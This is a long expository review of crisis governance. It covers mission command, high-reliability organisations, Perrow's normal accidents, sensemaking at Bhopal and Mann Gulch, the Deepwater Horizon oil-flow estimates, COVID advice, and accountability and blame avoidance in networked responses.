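A common intent is much easier to establish within a single organisation. The US Coast Guard, a military service that mostly does civil work, lists on-scene initiative among its operating principles. Before Hurricane Katrina reached land in August 2005, Coast Guard commanders moved aircraft and boats out of the storm's path. Crews followed the storm back in and began rescues the same day, without waiting for requests from the state or instructions from Washington.

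The Coast Guard rescued or evacuated about 33,500 of an estimated 60,000 people stranded by the flood. Roughly 24,100 were in immediate danger, many on rooftops, and about 9,400 were hospital patients. Crews had trained to the same procedures, so a pilot, a hoist operator and a rescue swimmer from three different stations could fly together without having met. The crew of a transport plane sent to inspect environmental damage stayed over New Orleans instead and relayed radio messages for the helicopters.

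The case supports mission command, but structure only partly explains the success. The Coast Guard had helicopters, boats and crews close by, and rescuing people from water is its everyday job. The purpose was also obvious without a written statement of intent, because pilots could see families on roofs. Other federal bodies had harder jobs, such as finding buses and shelter for tens of thousands of people, so comparing their results with the Coast Guard's is not entirely fair.

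Local initiative also reached its limit when crews had to hand over the people they had rescued. Helicopter and boat crews left many people on highway overpasses, where some waited a long time in the heat with little food or water. The congressional investigators praised the rescues but criticised the lack of coordination between the Coast Guard, the National Guard and other rescuers. It made sense for each crew to drop people at the nearest dry place and go back for more, but the operation also needed someone with a view of the whole to notice that the dry places were filling up and send buses.

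### Authority that moves during the event

Mission command pushes decisions down a chain of command, usually before the action starts. In some organisations, authority moves during the work to whoever knows most about the problem. Bigley and Roberts found this in a fire department that used the Incident Command System.

The idea came partly from research at Berkeley in the 1980s on *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous technology under pressure with very few serious failures. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described several of them, including US Navy aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. They observed three ways of working within the same organisation.

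In routine periods, people follow rank and standard procedures. When the pace rises, for instance when planes are landing on a carrier about once a minute, authority shifts to people with the relevant skill, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the deck can stop the landings. In air traffic control, colleagues gather round a controller with too many aircraft, watch for trouble and offer advice, while supervisors help rather than give orders. When traffic eases, the normal hierarchy returns.

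The third way of working, for emergencies such as a fire on deck, is surprisingly rigid, with everyone carrying out an assigned task that the crew has rehearsed many times. Authority therefore moves most freely when work is intense but of a familiar kind, while in the gravest events the crew follows a script. This works when planners have foreseen the emergency, but La Porte and Consolini's findings give much less guidance on one that nobody has planned for.

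Olivier Berthod and colleagues extended the research to networks in *From High-Reliability Organizations to High-Reliability Networks* (2017), a study of emergency services in Germany. They found that the network switched between modes of governance as demands changed. Unlike a carrier, whose captain can approve such a change, a network has nobody who can order all its members to switch. The members presumably need to agree beforehand who leads in each kind of event and when that lead ends, and to practise the arrangement.

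Wolbers and colleagues report a similar pattern in their research on emergency response, where command shifted between more centralised and more decentralised forms. Sometimes people at the front took over because they had the best view of events, and sometimes the response split into separately controlled groups that kept working when the larger whole could not. Leaders and lines of communication could change during the response, so an organisation chart from the first hour may be a poor guide to who is making decisions in the fifth.

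### Perrow's contradiction

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that for some technologies no distribution of authority is right. He classified systems by two properties. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect and cannot immediately see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack to stop a failure from spreading.

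| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Either form can work (most manufacturing) | Decentralised (universities) |
| **Tight coupling** | Centralised (dams) | Both at once (nuclear power plants) |

Complexity calls for decentralisation, because the people closest to the problem have to investigate and try things out. Tight coupling leaves no time to experiment, so it calls for centralisation, with everyone carrying out set steps immediately and exactly. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because their instruments and training led them to believe that the reactor system held too much water. Strict obedience to the automatic safety system would have helped them, but in another accident the set procedure might be wrong and only an operator's doubts could prevent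 disaster. Perrow concluded that an organisation cannot train people both to obey without question and to question everything, so serious accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run.

The reliability researchers replied that organisations can do both at different times, as the carriers do. In 1987 the psychologist Karl Weick added that an organisation can centralise the assumptions people work from, through training, stories and shared values, and then let them make their own decisions. An operator far from headquarters will then tend to decide as headquarters would have. Commander's intent rests on the same principle, though Weick's version takes years to instil and covers situations that no order mentions.

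Perrow's side has two good objections. First, the best-known successes may not belong in the difficult corner of the table. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and can hold planes on the ground, and a carrier can wave off a landing. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that such organisations had reduced the coupling rather than learned to live with it. Second, a good record can be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of close calls behind the apparently excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better than the rival theory did.

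The reliability researchers have shown that authority can move quickly and safely among people who train together constantly, but not that this works when a failure spreads faster than anyone can understand it. In that situation it is more dependable to slow the system down, as an air traffic controller does by keeping planes on the ground, because this gives experts time to find the cause and a central authority time to hear them.

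## Understanding and explaining a crisis under technical uncertainty

Slowing down a failing system helps only if people use the time to question their first explanation, which the operators at Three Mile Island were slow to do. Such questioning is part of *sensemaking*, working out what is happening from incomplete and conflicting signals. Leaders also have to explain events to the public, a task called *meaning-making*. Both are hardest when only a few people understand the technology.

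### Acting in order to understand

Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, argues that people in a crisis often cannot find out what is happening before they act, because they learn what they are facing by doing something and watching the result. If a gauge in a chemical plant jumps, the operator may tap it, telephone a supervisor or go and look at the tank. Each response changes what the operator sees next, and after a few responses the operator has partly shaped the situation. The choice is therefore between "dangerous action which produces understanding and safe inaction which produces confusion".

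Weick's main case is the gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. Managers had decided to keep the production of the most dangerous chemical secret, partly to avoid alarming people. During the leak, staff switched the warning siren off after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes. Weick thinks the earlier decision helps to explain this, because people who make a voluntary, public and irreversible choice build a justification for it and then stop examining that justification. He suggests looking at who has publicly made confident claims about a technology, since those claims have probably had the least scrutiny.

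Weick also warns that centralisation can move a problem to people who know less about it. According to workers at Bhopal, the superintendent who came to take charge was from the administrative side of the plant and asked them what to do. Weick worked from other people's accounts of one disaster, so this mechanism is plausible but he did not measure its effect, and many public commitments do no harm.

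### A fire that should have been out by morning

In August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, and met a ranger who was already there. The spotters on the plane expected a "10:00 fire", one that the crew would have under control by ten the next morning, but 13 of the 16 men died.

Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) describes how the crew kept their first label for the fire despite the evidence against it. The flames looked fierce, but one man was taking photographs and the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped for supper, so the others concluded that the fire could not be serious. Then Dodge saw that it had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the crew uphill and told them to drop their tools. The flames behind them were soon moving at about 11 kilometres an hour. Dodge lit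 a second fire in the grass in front of the crew and ordered them to lie down in its ashes, where there would be nothing left to burn. Nobody obeyed, but Dodge lay down there himself and survived.

Weick argues that the crew lost its understanding of the situation and its structure at the same time. The men barely knew one another or their foreman, Dodge. The second in command normally walked at the back and repeated orders, but he had been leading the line in Dodge's absence, and the line had spread out. Once the men had dropped their tools, they were hardly a fire crew any more, and an order to walk into a fire sounded mad.

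Weick calls what followed panic, which is doubtful. Two of the men who ran for the ridge got through a gap in the rock unhurt, so running was a reasonable choice given what they could see. The more useful lesson is that Dodge understood the danger and found a solution in time, but could not get anyone else to share his understanding in the seconds available. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, by Parrish, Clark and Holloway, examines the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. It puts more weight on the fire itself, which kept changing the conditions the crew was trying to understand.

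### Sensemaking between levels of government

*The Politics of Crisis Management*, a 2005 book by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart, Eric Stern and Bengt Sundelius, sets out five tasks for crisis leaders: sensemaking, decision-making, meaning-making, ending the crisis and learning from it. The seven tasks in the TransCrisis project come from this work. If Weick is right, leaders can't finish sensemaking before they start making decisions, because they find out what is going on partly by making decisions.

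Boin and Cynthia Renaud, a senior police officer, examined joint sensemaking across levels of government in a 2013 article. Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers (2017) explain in *The Crisis Approach* that this is difficult because operational commanders and political leaders have different responsibilities. A fire commander needs to know which road is open now, whereas a minister needs to know whether the hospitals will be full next week and what the public will ask tonight. Experienced responders also compare what they see with earlier incidents and do what worked then, but few ministers have seen a comparable crisis. If the operations centre simply forwards its reports, the minister gets a lot of detail that answers few of their questions.

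Boin, Cadar and Donnelley recommend that leaders rehearse a common method before any crisis. It should cover how to share information across boundaries, how to set out possible futures, and how leaders tell subordinates exactly what information to report. Asking for specific information is probably the easiest improvement, because it reduces the number of reports people have to send and read.

These gaps can also appear within a single city, as they did after a gunman opened fire on a tram in Utrecht in March 2019. Wolbers, who studied the response, found that groups at different locations developed partial pictures of the attack as the command structure expanded. A shared display can show that these pictures differ, but someone still has to ask why they do.

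### Which experts to hear

Few ministers can check an epidemiologist's model, and few are likely to be able to check an advanced AI system. They have to judge the experts instead, and Britain's experience of COVID-19 shows how this can go wrong even when the scientists are very good.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report (July 2024) that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's main strategy, which dated from 2011, dealt with influenza and put more effort into coping with the effects of a spreading virus than into stopping the spread. The inquiry found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissent, and that *groupthink*, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement, often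 undermined their advice. It recommended *red teams*, groups of outsiders whose job is to attack the prevailing view.

The second report (November 2025) covered decisions made during the pandemic. The inquiry thought that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that ministers had never told it clearly what they were trying to achieve. Scientists can estimate how many people will die under each policy, but they can't say how many lost jobs or school days are worth accepting to prevent those deaths. If nobody tells them, they have to guess what the government wants. Ministers said throughout that they were "following the science", which hid the fact that most of the hard choices were political.

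*Diverging sensemaking frames during the initial phases of the COVID-19 outbreak* describes how Danish politicians and health authorities clashed in public and in private. The politicians saw the early epidemic as chaos, in which they had to act fast to avert disaster, with or without scientific evidence. The health authorities saw a complicated problem, in which they should keep revising their advice as data came in. Each approach suits a different kind of question. Evidence was the right basis for estimating the virus's death rate, but no study could settle in time whether to close the schools that week.

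A leader can test advice without fully understanding it by asking each expert which observation would change their mind, and whether they measured the thing in question or inferred it. It also helps to keep a written list of the explanations still being considered and what each one predicts for the next day. Unwritten explanations are easy to forget when the first one starts to look convincing.

### When to decide

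Leaders do not need to know which explanation is right before they act. Suppose hundreds of people in a town fall ill, and doctors put the chance of contaminated tap water at 25 per cent and contaminated food at 75 per cent. A notice telling everyone to boil their water does 5 units of harm a day. If the water is the cause, each day without a notice does 60 units of harm. A laboratory will identify the cause tomorrow. Waiting for the result would do 15 units of harm on average (25 per cent of 60), so the mayor should issue the notice today, even though food is the more likely cause. Issuing the notice is the better choice whenever the chance of contaminated water is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent.

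Suppose the mayor could also replace the pipes for 2,000 units. The notice already protects people, so waiting another day would do little harm, and the mayor should wait for the laboratory's results before replacing them. In general, cheap, reversible steps need much weaker evidence than expensive, permanent ones.

The notice is also an experiment of the kind Weick describes. If new cases fall, the water becomes the likelier cause. But if the mayor withdraws the suspect food on the same day, a fall in cases won't show which measure worked. Doing both may still be worthwhile, but the mayor should know about this drawback in advance.

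Real leaders rarely have such figures, but a rough estimate of the harm from waiting is often enough. In March 2020 infections in Britain were doubling roughly every three days, so a week's delay meant about five times as many. The Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but probably few other decisions in the pandemic were as sensitive to a few days' delay. The inquiry also criticised the idea, influential at the time, that the government should hold back restrictions because the public would soon tire of them, and found no basis for it in behavioural science.

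### How much oil was escaping

The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 shows all of these problems. The drilling rig sank on 22 April. On 23 April Rear Admiral Mary Landry of the Coast Guard, then the senior federal official in the response, said on television that no oil was coming from the wellhead or from the *riser*, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. Nobody had yet inspected the riser. Within a day, BP's remotely operated vehicles found two leaks in it.

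*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a preliminary staff paper from the national commission that investigated the spill, traces the estimates that followed.

| Date (2010) | Source | Barrels of oil a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 | None given |
| 27 April | SkyTruth, an independent group | 5,000–20,000 | Satellite images of the slick |
| 28 April | Coast Guard, citing government scientists | Up to 5,000 | One scientist's estimate from the look of the main leak |
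| 13 May | Three university scientists | 10,000–50,000 | A 30-second video of the main leak, if half of what escaped was oil |
| 27 May | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–19,000 | Video, aerial images and the amount of oil captured |
| 15 June | Government teams | 35,000–60,000 | Mainly a new pressure sensor, with video |
| 2 August | Government teams | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings as the well was closed |

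The scientific literature supports the last row. McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012), in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, put the flow at roughly 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day and the total at about 5 million barrels. Several of them had produced the estimates under review, so the review is not a fully independent check, but different methods, including sonar, video analysis and pressure modelling, gave similar answers. The first official figure was too low by a factor of at least 50, and the second by a factor of at least ten.

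The figure of 5,000 came from a single page that a government scientist sent, unasked, to Landry's scientific adviser. He assumed that the oil and gas were leaving a hole 40 centimetres wide at 15 centimetres a second, and that half of the mixture was oil. This gives

π × (0.2 m)² × 0.15 m/s × ½ ≈ 0.0094 cubic metres of oil a second

or about 5,100 barrels a day. But he had written that the speed could be anywhere between 7 and 30 centimetres a second, which gives a range of about 2,400 to 10,200 barrels, and he had left out the second leak. He called the result a very rough estimate and meant it as a warning that 1,000 was several times too low. By the time it reached the public it was the official figure, and it remained so for a month.

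### Dependence on the company's data

BP controlled the vehicles at the well, so it also controlled nearly all the evidence about the flow. On 1 May it asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to examine the failed equipment on the sea floor, which would have included measuring the flow. It then cancelled the job, saying it had to concentrate on containing the oil, and Woods Hole did not take its measurements until 31 May. BP released the first short video of the leak on 12 May, and within a day three university scientists had used it to produce estimates far above the official one. BP told a radio network that nobody could measure the flow accurately.

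BP knew more about the oil flow than it disclosed. When it pleaded guilty to criminal charges, it admitted that a senior executive had withheld documents from Congress and manipulated estimates to make the flow look smaller, according to the Department of Justice. At the same time, BP's own engineers were using sophisticated methods that gave much higher results, the department said in an earlier statement. A jury later acquitted the executive of lying to investigators. The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, fined BP $525 million for misleading investors about the flow.

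During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, federal officials had the legal power to demand better data, but early on they seem to have lacked someone who knew which data to ask for. In mid-June a team under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, a physicist, had BP install a pressure sensor above the well, and the official estimate of the oil flow roughly doubled within days.

The low flow estimates may have harmed the clean-up less than one would expect. Responders insisted that they had prepared for the worst case, which an internal Coast Guard report had put at 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day as early as 23 April. The commission's staff found no firm evidence to contradict them, though staff thought the low estimates might have hindered attempts to stop the leak at the well. But the government never published the worst-case figure. Staff heard that the White House budget office had refused government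 scientists permission to release their own worst-case models. Officials therefore told the public that the response did not depend on the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, without saying what it did depend on.

### Competing accounts and early certainty

A leader's account of a crisis competes with those of opponents, companies and victims. Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers point out that if a rival account wins, people will neither understand nor respect the leader's decisions. People who already distrust the government will still distrust it in an emergency. Officials also start at a disadvantage because they need time to check facts, which their critics may not do. This tempts officials to sound more certain than they are.

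On 4 August 2010, after the well in the Gulf of Mexico had been closed, the White House adviser Carol Browner said on television that more than three quarters of the oil was gone. She was relying on a calculation designed to tell clean-up crews how much oil was left for them to collect. It estimated that responders had captured, burned or skimmed only 25 per cent. Another 49 per cent had evaporated, dissolved or dispersed, and much of this was still in the water. At a briefing the same afternoon, the head of the government's ocean agency said that at least half was gone.

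Boin, McConnell and colleagues (2020), in *Leading in a crisis*, advise leaders to tell the public what they know, what they do not know and what they cannot know. Experiments suggest that admitting doubt reduces trust only slightly, contrary to the usual objection that it destroys trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a number with a range around it trusted the number and its source only slightly less than readers who saw the number alone. Vague wording, such as a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

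In survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty of scientific projections could raise support at first, but that later reversals could weaken the gain or even reduce trust in science. Like the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, theirs tested reactions to short texts. Van der Bles and colleagues also mostly used topics such as unemployment, which frighten people less than a spreading poison. Despite these limits, the findings give leaders a reason to publish a range early, especially when the first estimate is likely to change.

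Explaining a crisis to the public involves more than giving estimates. *Meaning making by public leaders in times of crisis*, which draws on interviews with Dutch mayors about 94 cases, identifies four roles the mayors took: mourner-in-chief, orchestrator, advocate and "buddy". The mayors were describing their own conduct, so the study is better evidence of what they thought the public needed than of what worked. Even so, a leader who only reads out estimates will probably leave grieving or frightened people feeling ignored.

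### One interpretation or several

A single centre of analysis gives everyone the same picture, so agencies don't work against each other, but its mistakes spread to all of them. Several centres can catch each other's errors. Suppose any team has a 20 per cent chance of settling on the wrong explanation. If three teams work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is below 1 per cent. If all three use the same misleading data from one company, that chance stays close to 20 per cent.

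The Gulf estimates fit this reasoning. The Flow Rate Technical Group included outside scientists, one of them a prominent critic of the early figures, but its first estimate was still far too low. Adding experts helped less than adding a new kind of evidence. Governments that want independent analysis therefore also have to fund independent measurement, or at least make the company give its raw data to more than one team.

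Several teams will also disagree, and someone has to decide how to interpret the disagreement. In the example, a leader who always sided with the majority would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which is better than 20 per cent. But most of the benefit comes from asking why one team differs, because the answer usually shows which measurement to take next.

Analysts can still compete while one spokesperson reports the results, and conflicting instructions are dangerous when people have to act at once. But a single spokesperson can hide the analysts' disagreement. On 27 May 2010 the Department of the Interior announced that 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day was the only range consistent with all three methods. According to the commission's staff, the video team had contributed only its members' *minimum* estimates. Some members had also produced maximum estimates above 50,000, which the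 government did not release. It also withheld appendices that showed the team's differences of opinion. The announcement misled anyone who took the range as a best estimate, as its title suggested.

A spokesperson can avoid this by giving the full range, briefly explaining why experts differ, and saying when the next estimate is due, while the analysts publish their data and methods for others to check. Opponents will quote the dissenters, but they will do that anyway once the disagreement leaks, when it will look like a cover-up. Publishing disagreement about the cause need not weaken the instructions. In the town with the sick residents, doctors who disagree about whether the food or the water is to blame can still tell people to boil the water.

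## Accountability and blame in networked responses

When the residents of that town recover, they will want to know who let the water or food become contaminated and who was slow to warn them. *Accountability* means that officials must explain their conduct to a body, such as a parliament, court or inquiry, that can question them and impose consequences. Blame only requires that people attribute a bad result to someone, so an official can be widely blamed without ever giving a proper account.

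### The problem of many hands

Suppose a flood kills 12 people in a care home. The forecasters underestimated the river, and the county's evacuation plan contained an old telephone number. The bus company had sent its drivers elsewhere, the police had closed the best road, and the home's manager waited for an order. The residents might have lived if any one of these things had gone differently, yet no one involved seems to deserve the blame for 12 deaths. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands. He argues that when many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

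Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks that two common ways round the problem both distort responsibility. One is to blame whoever is at the top, who may have been unable to prevent the outcome, or who may "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. The other is to blame the whole organisation, which treats all its members alike whatever they did. Thompson would instead ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if a competent official would have expected that kind of mistake. Nor is "somebody else would have done the same", because everyone involved could say it. The planner who never checked the telephone numbers is therefore responsible for a useless plan, though not for the flood. Thompson admits that the individual shares of responsibility may still add up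 to much less than the harm.

Accountability is harder to enforce in a network. Inside one organisation, a superior can demand an explanation from everyone. In a flood response, the county answers to voters, the bus company to its owners and customers, and the police to their own chiefs, so nobody can demand an explanation from all of them.

In 2011, Koliba, Mills and Zia applied this idea to Hurricane Katrina. They distinguished democratic accountability (to voters, elected officials and courts), market accountability (to owners and customers) and administrative accountability (to superiors, professional standards and partners). Each kind had weaknesses in the response to Katrina. For example, federal and state officials disputed who was in charge, and FEMA awarded large contracts for temporary housing without competition. Boersma and colleagues draw on the 2011 study to argue that the official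 network shut out companies and affected residents, who had to negotiate for a say. Residents had the most reason to demand an explanation, but they therefore had little access to the people who could give one.

### How officials avoid blame

People tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains, so officials usually have more to lose from blame than to gain from credit. The political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the ways officials avoid blame into three strategies, which Kuipers and Brändström review in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*.

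In a *presentational* strategy, officials choose their words to limit the damage. They often retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. Kuipers and Brändström cite a meta-study of organisations under attack in which denial was the most common response and the least effective, while correcting the problem worked best.

An *agency* strategy settles in advance who will formally hold responsibility. A minister may hand a risky task to a contractor, a regional government or a body at arm's length from the ministry. This does not reliably protect the minister from blame, because such bodies often turn on the minister when things go wrong.

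A *policy* strategy relies on defensive procedures that leave officials little to decide, such as a rule that a particular river level triggers an evacuation. If the evacuation proves unnecessary, officials can point to the rule. The same rule may speed up a response, so a fixed procedure alone is not evidence of blame avoidance. The procedure becomes harmful when officials keep following it after it has plainly stopped fitting the situation.

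Governments can also move authority between levels during a crisis. In a 2022 article on COVID-19 in Europe, Scott Greer and colleagues argued that heads of government centralise when they expect credit and decentralise when they expect blame. They found that most governments centralised in the first wave and that many later handed decisions back. Spain's government, for example, put the regional health services under the national health minister in March 2020. When infections surged again that autumn, a new decree gave the regional presidents the job of applying restrictions.

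Better motives could also explain this timing. By the autumn, outbreaks differed more from place to place, and regional leaders had objected to losing their powers. To show that blame was the reason, researchers would need cases in which handing over authority was politically convenient but made no practical sense.

Centralisation doesn't stop governments from shifting blame. A government that has taken over other authorities' powers has fewer officials to blame, but it can still blame citizens. *Blame avoidance in hard times* found that as governance became more consolidated during the pandemic, the government it studied increasingly shifted blame and responsibility onto citizens.

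### Reputation outside the network

Theories of networks usually assume that members cooperate because they want their partners to trust them. Moynihan (2012), in *Extra-Network Organizational Reputation and Blame Avoidance in Networks*, argues that this overlooks how members want to be seen by people outside the network. Agencies often belong to a crisis network because politics or the law requires it, and they may care at least as much about their reputation with politicians and the public as with one another. When the response fails, they have a reason to blame their partners, and doing so damages trust and coordination.

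After Hurricane Katrina, federal and Louisiana officials blamed each other. Michael Brown, who headed FEMA during the storm, told a House committee that his biggest mistake had been failing to recognise early enough that Louisiana was "dysfunctional". An organisation that expects its partners to testify against it has good reason to insist on written requests and to withhold uncertain information, even while people still need rescuing.

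Moynihan's argument about Katrina is convincing, but it does not show how common the problem is. *Blame Avoidance and Network Coordination*, a working-paper version, presents Katrina as a case where blame avoidance was especially likely because the political risks were high and public attention was intense. Agencies that fight wildfires together every summer have more to lose by shifting blame onto each other.

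Blame-shifting had mixed results for the politicians too. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that national politicians persuaded some of the public that the state was at fault, though the effect depended on people's existing views. President Bush still received most of the blame. According to *Leadership Style, Crisis Response and Blame Management* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2010), his attempts to deflect it made him look out of touch. His administration opposed an independent commission and withheld documents from the two congressional inquiries, but it could not stop reporters from investigating.

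### Two experiments on whom the public blames

In May 2006, nine months after Hurricane Katrina, Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested how people allocate blame. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults online, according to *Assigning Blame* (2006), a record of the study kept by the terrorism research consortium START. Respondents ranked seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some saw the officials' party affiliations, some saw their job titles and some saw both.

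Party labels led people to put more blame on officials of the other party, while job titles led them to judge more by what each official was responsible for. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) also found that titles moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction. So the public can use information about who was responsible for what, at least when a survey states it briefly, though television viewers are likely to hear the party label as well.

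The other experiment tested Hood's agency strategy. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary town. Participants rated the quality of the streets at about 9 out of 100. The researchers then randomly split them into four groups of 250, which differed only in what they read about who managed the repairs. Participants scored how far local politicians were to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

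| What participants read about who managed the repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |
| A separate unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private company under contract | 77.9 |

Politicians who managed the repairs themselves received about five points more blame than they did from the group that read nothing. Delegation to an internal unit reduced blame by about four points compared with hands-on management (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). The reduction for a private company was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The two reductions did not differ significantly, so these results do not show that only internal delegation protects politicians. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024), with 3,600 participants,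 found that contracting out did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the West.

Delegation therefore seems to shift some blame, but not much. Even the least-blamed politicians in the English study scored above 75. That study was about potholes, though, and people may judge leaders differently when neighbours have died.

Leaders may also overestimate how much they gain by avoiding blame. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Sweden's prime minister blamed various others for a slow response and suffered a political backlash. Norway's government accepted responsibility for similar failings and came out with more legitimacy, according to Boin and colleagues. Survey experiments in Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022) also suggest that leaders can benefit from taking responsibility in a crisis. This is compatible with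 the pothole results, since people can blame politicians for a failure and still respect them for admitting it.

### Does a single lead make accountability clear?

With a single lead, everyone knows whom to question, but this only partly solves the problem of many hands because the lead may not have caused the failure. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, Congress and the press could ask Thad Allen to explain the federal response, whereas after Katrina they had to piece together the accounts of several rival officials. Allen could fairly answer for how federal agencies worked together, but he had not designed BP's well and could not give orders to governors.

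A lead official with few powers mainly serves as someone to blame. Michael Brown, the principal federal official for Hurricane Katrina, had no operational authority in that role, yet the homeland security secretary took him off the response 11 days after the storm, and he resigned three days later. Brown had made serious mistakes of his own, but his departure left the overlap between the two main federal posts in place.

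The political scientist Richard Ellis described how American presidents use subordinates as "lightning rods" that draw criticism away from them. Boin and colleagues note that this works less well the more the public expects the president to be in command. Appointing someone to lead the response to a national emergency may therefore not protect a head of government much from blame, and the head of government may not support the lead once criticism starts.

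Central authority also makes it easy for subordinates to protect themselves by sending decisions upward. Suppose a local official must decide whether to evacuate a care home and has a 90 per cent chance of being right. A right decision earns 1 point of credit and a wrong one brings 15 points of blame. On average, the official loses 0.6 points by deciding and nothing by passing the question to the lead. The official will therefore pass it on even if the lead, who knows less about the home, would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

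These defensive requests also join the lead's queue, and if the lead is already busy, a few more an hour can badly delay everyone else's. How often officials pass decisions up to protect themselves is uncertain, because Moynihan's work concerns agencies that pass blame upward rather than decisions, and officials may also refer decisions upward for good reasons, such as effects on other places. The remedy is for the lead to state which decisions belong to others and then defend people who made them in good faith.

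### Decision logs, role charters and inquiries

A decision log is a record that staff write during the crisis. A useful entry gives the time, the decision, the person who made it, what that person knew, the options they rejected and any objections. Such entries let investigators separate bad decisions from reasonable ones that turned out badly, which is very hard to do from memory. The log also helps the next shift, as the Norwegian police learned in 2011 when a new officer took over without an up-to-date one.

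Keeping a log takes time, so busy commanders need someone else to write it. Officials who fear the log will also move the real discussion elsewhere. Boris Johnson, prime minister during the pandemic, could not give the UK Covid-19 Inquiry his WhatsApp messages from the pandemic's first months. A log therefore needs a rule that covers private messages, and some assurance that an honest entry will not be used selectively against its author.

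A role charter is an agreement, signed before a crisis, that sets out who decides what, who must be consulted and what the lead has no power to do. In the flood, the home's manager would have known from it whether to wait for an order. Investigators can also judge each member against the charter. It is less likely to correct public opinion about who is to blame. A survey experiment in *Decoding blame and accountability* found that citizens blamed the higher levels of a collaboration as well as the front-line body that had failed, and that clearly defining each sector's role did not correct their mistakes. This looks inconsistent with Malhotra and Kuo's result on job titles, but many participants already felt negatively about the international charities in the collaboration, which may explain the difference. Members may also protect themselves by refusing urgent work that the charter does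 not assign to them, so it should specify who acts when nobody else does.

Independent inquiries are the usual way to question all the members of a network together. However, the government normally sets an inquiry's terms, so an inquiry into a football disaster ordered while everyone is worried about hooligans may neglect crowd control. Inquiries can also come too late. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2002 over the failure to protect Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995, by which time many of the responsible politicians had left office. Inquiries do not reliably calm the public either. Kuipers and Brändström cite research by Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan in which people found independent inquiries no more credible than partisan ones unless the findings were very critical of the government.

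Inquiries also have to choose between learning and blaming. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to single out individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson accepts that this made political sense, but objects that a report that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for future officials. But witnesses will say less if their evidence can end their careers. A reasonable compromise is to assign learning and punishment to separate bodies, as with accident investigators and prosecutors, although prosecutors rarely ignore what investigators publish.

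Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the *design* of the system. They would monitor how the organisations work together and recommend changes. If they ignored a known defect, they could fairly be blamed for the consequences, however many other people contributed. Such an overseer could, for example, have demanded a correction when the exercise before Katrina exposed the confusion between the two federal posts. Overseers need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which they tend to get from colleagues and friends in the organisations they oversee. A board could combine former responders from other regions with members who have never worked in the field, and publish its warnings so that ministers could not later deny having received them.

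## What comparisons of centralised and networked responses have found

Researchers have produced little evidence that either centralised command or networked governance gets better results, partly because crises are hard to compare and partly because most studies do not measure how much harm a response prevented. An oversight board can spot an out-of-date plan without such evidence, but it needs it before recommending a stronger commander or a looser network.

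### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Large crises are rare. If they went badly half the time under a single command and 40 per cent of the time under a network, a researcher would need about 390 crises managed each way to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Buck and colleagues studied nine disasters, and Moynihan studied six.

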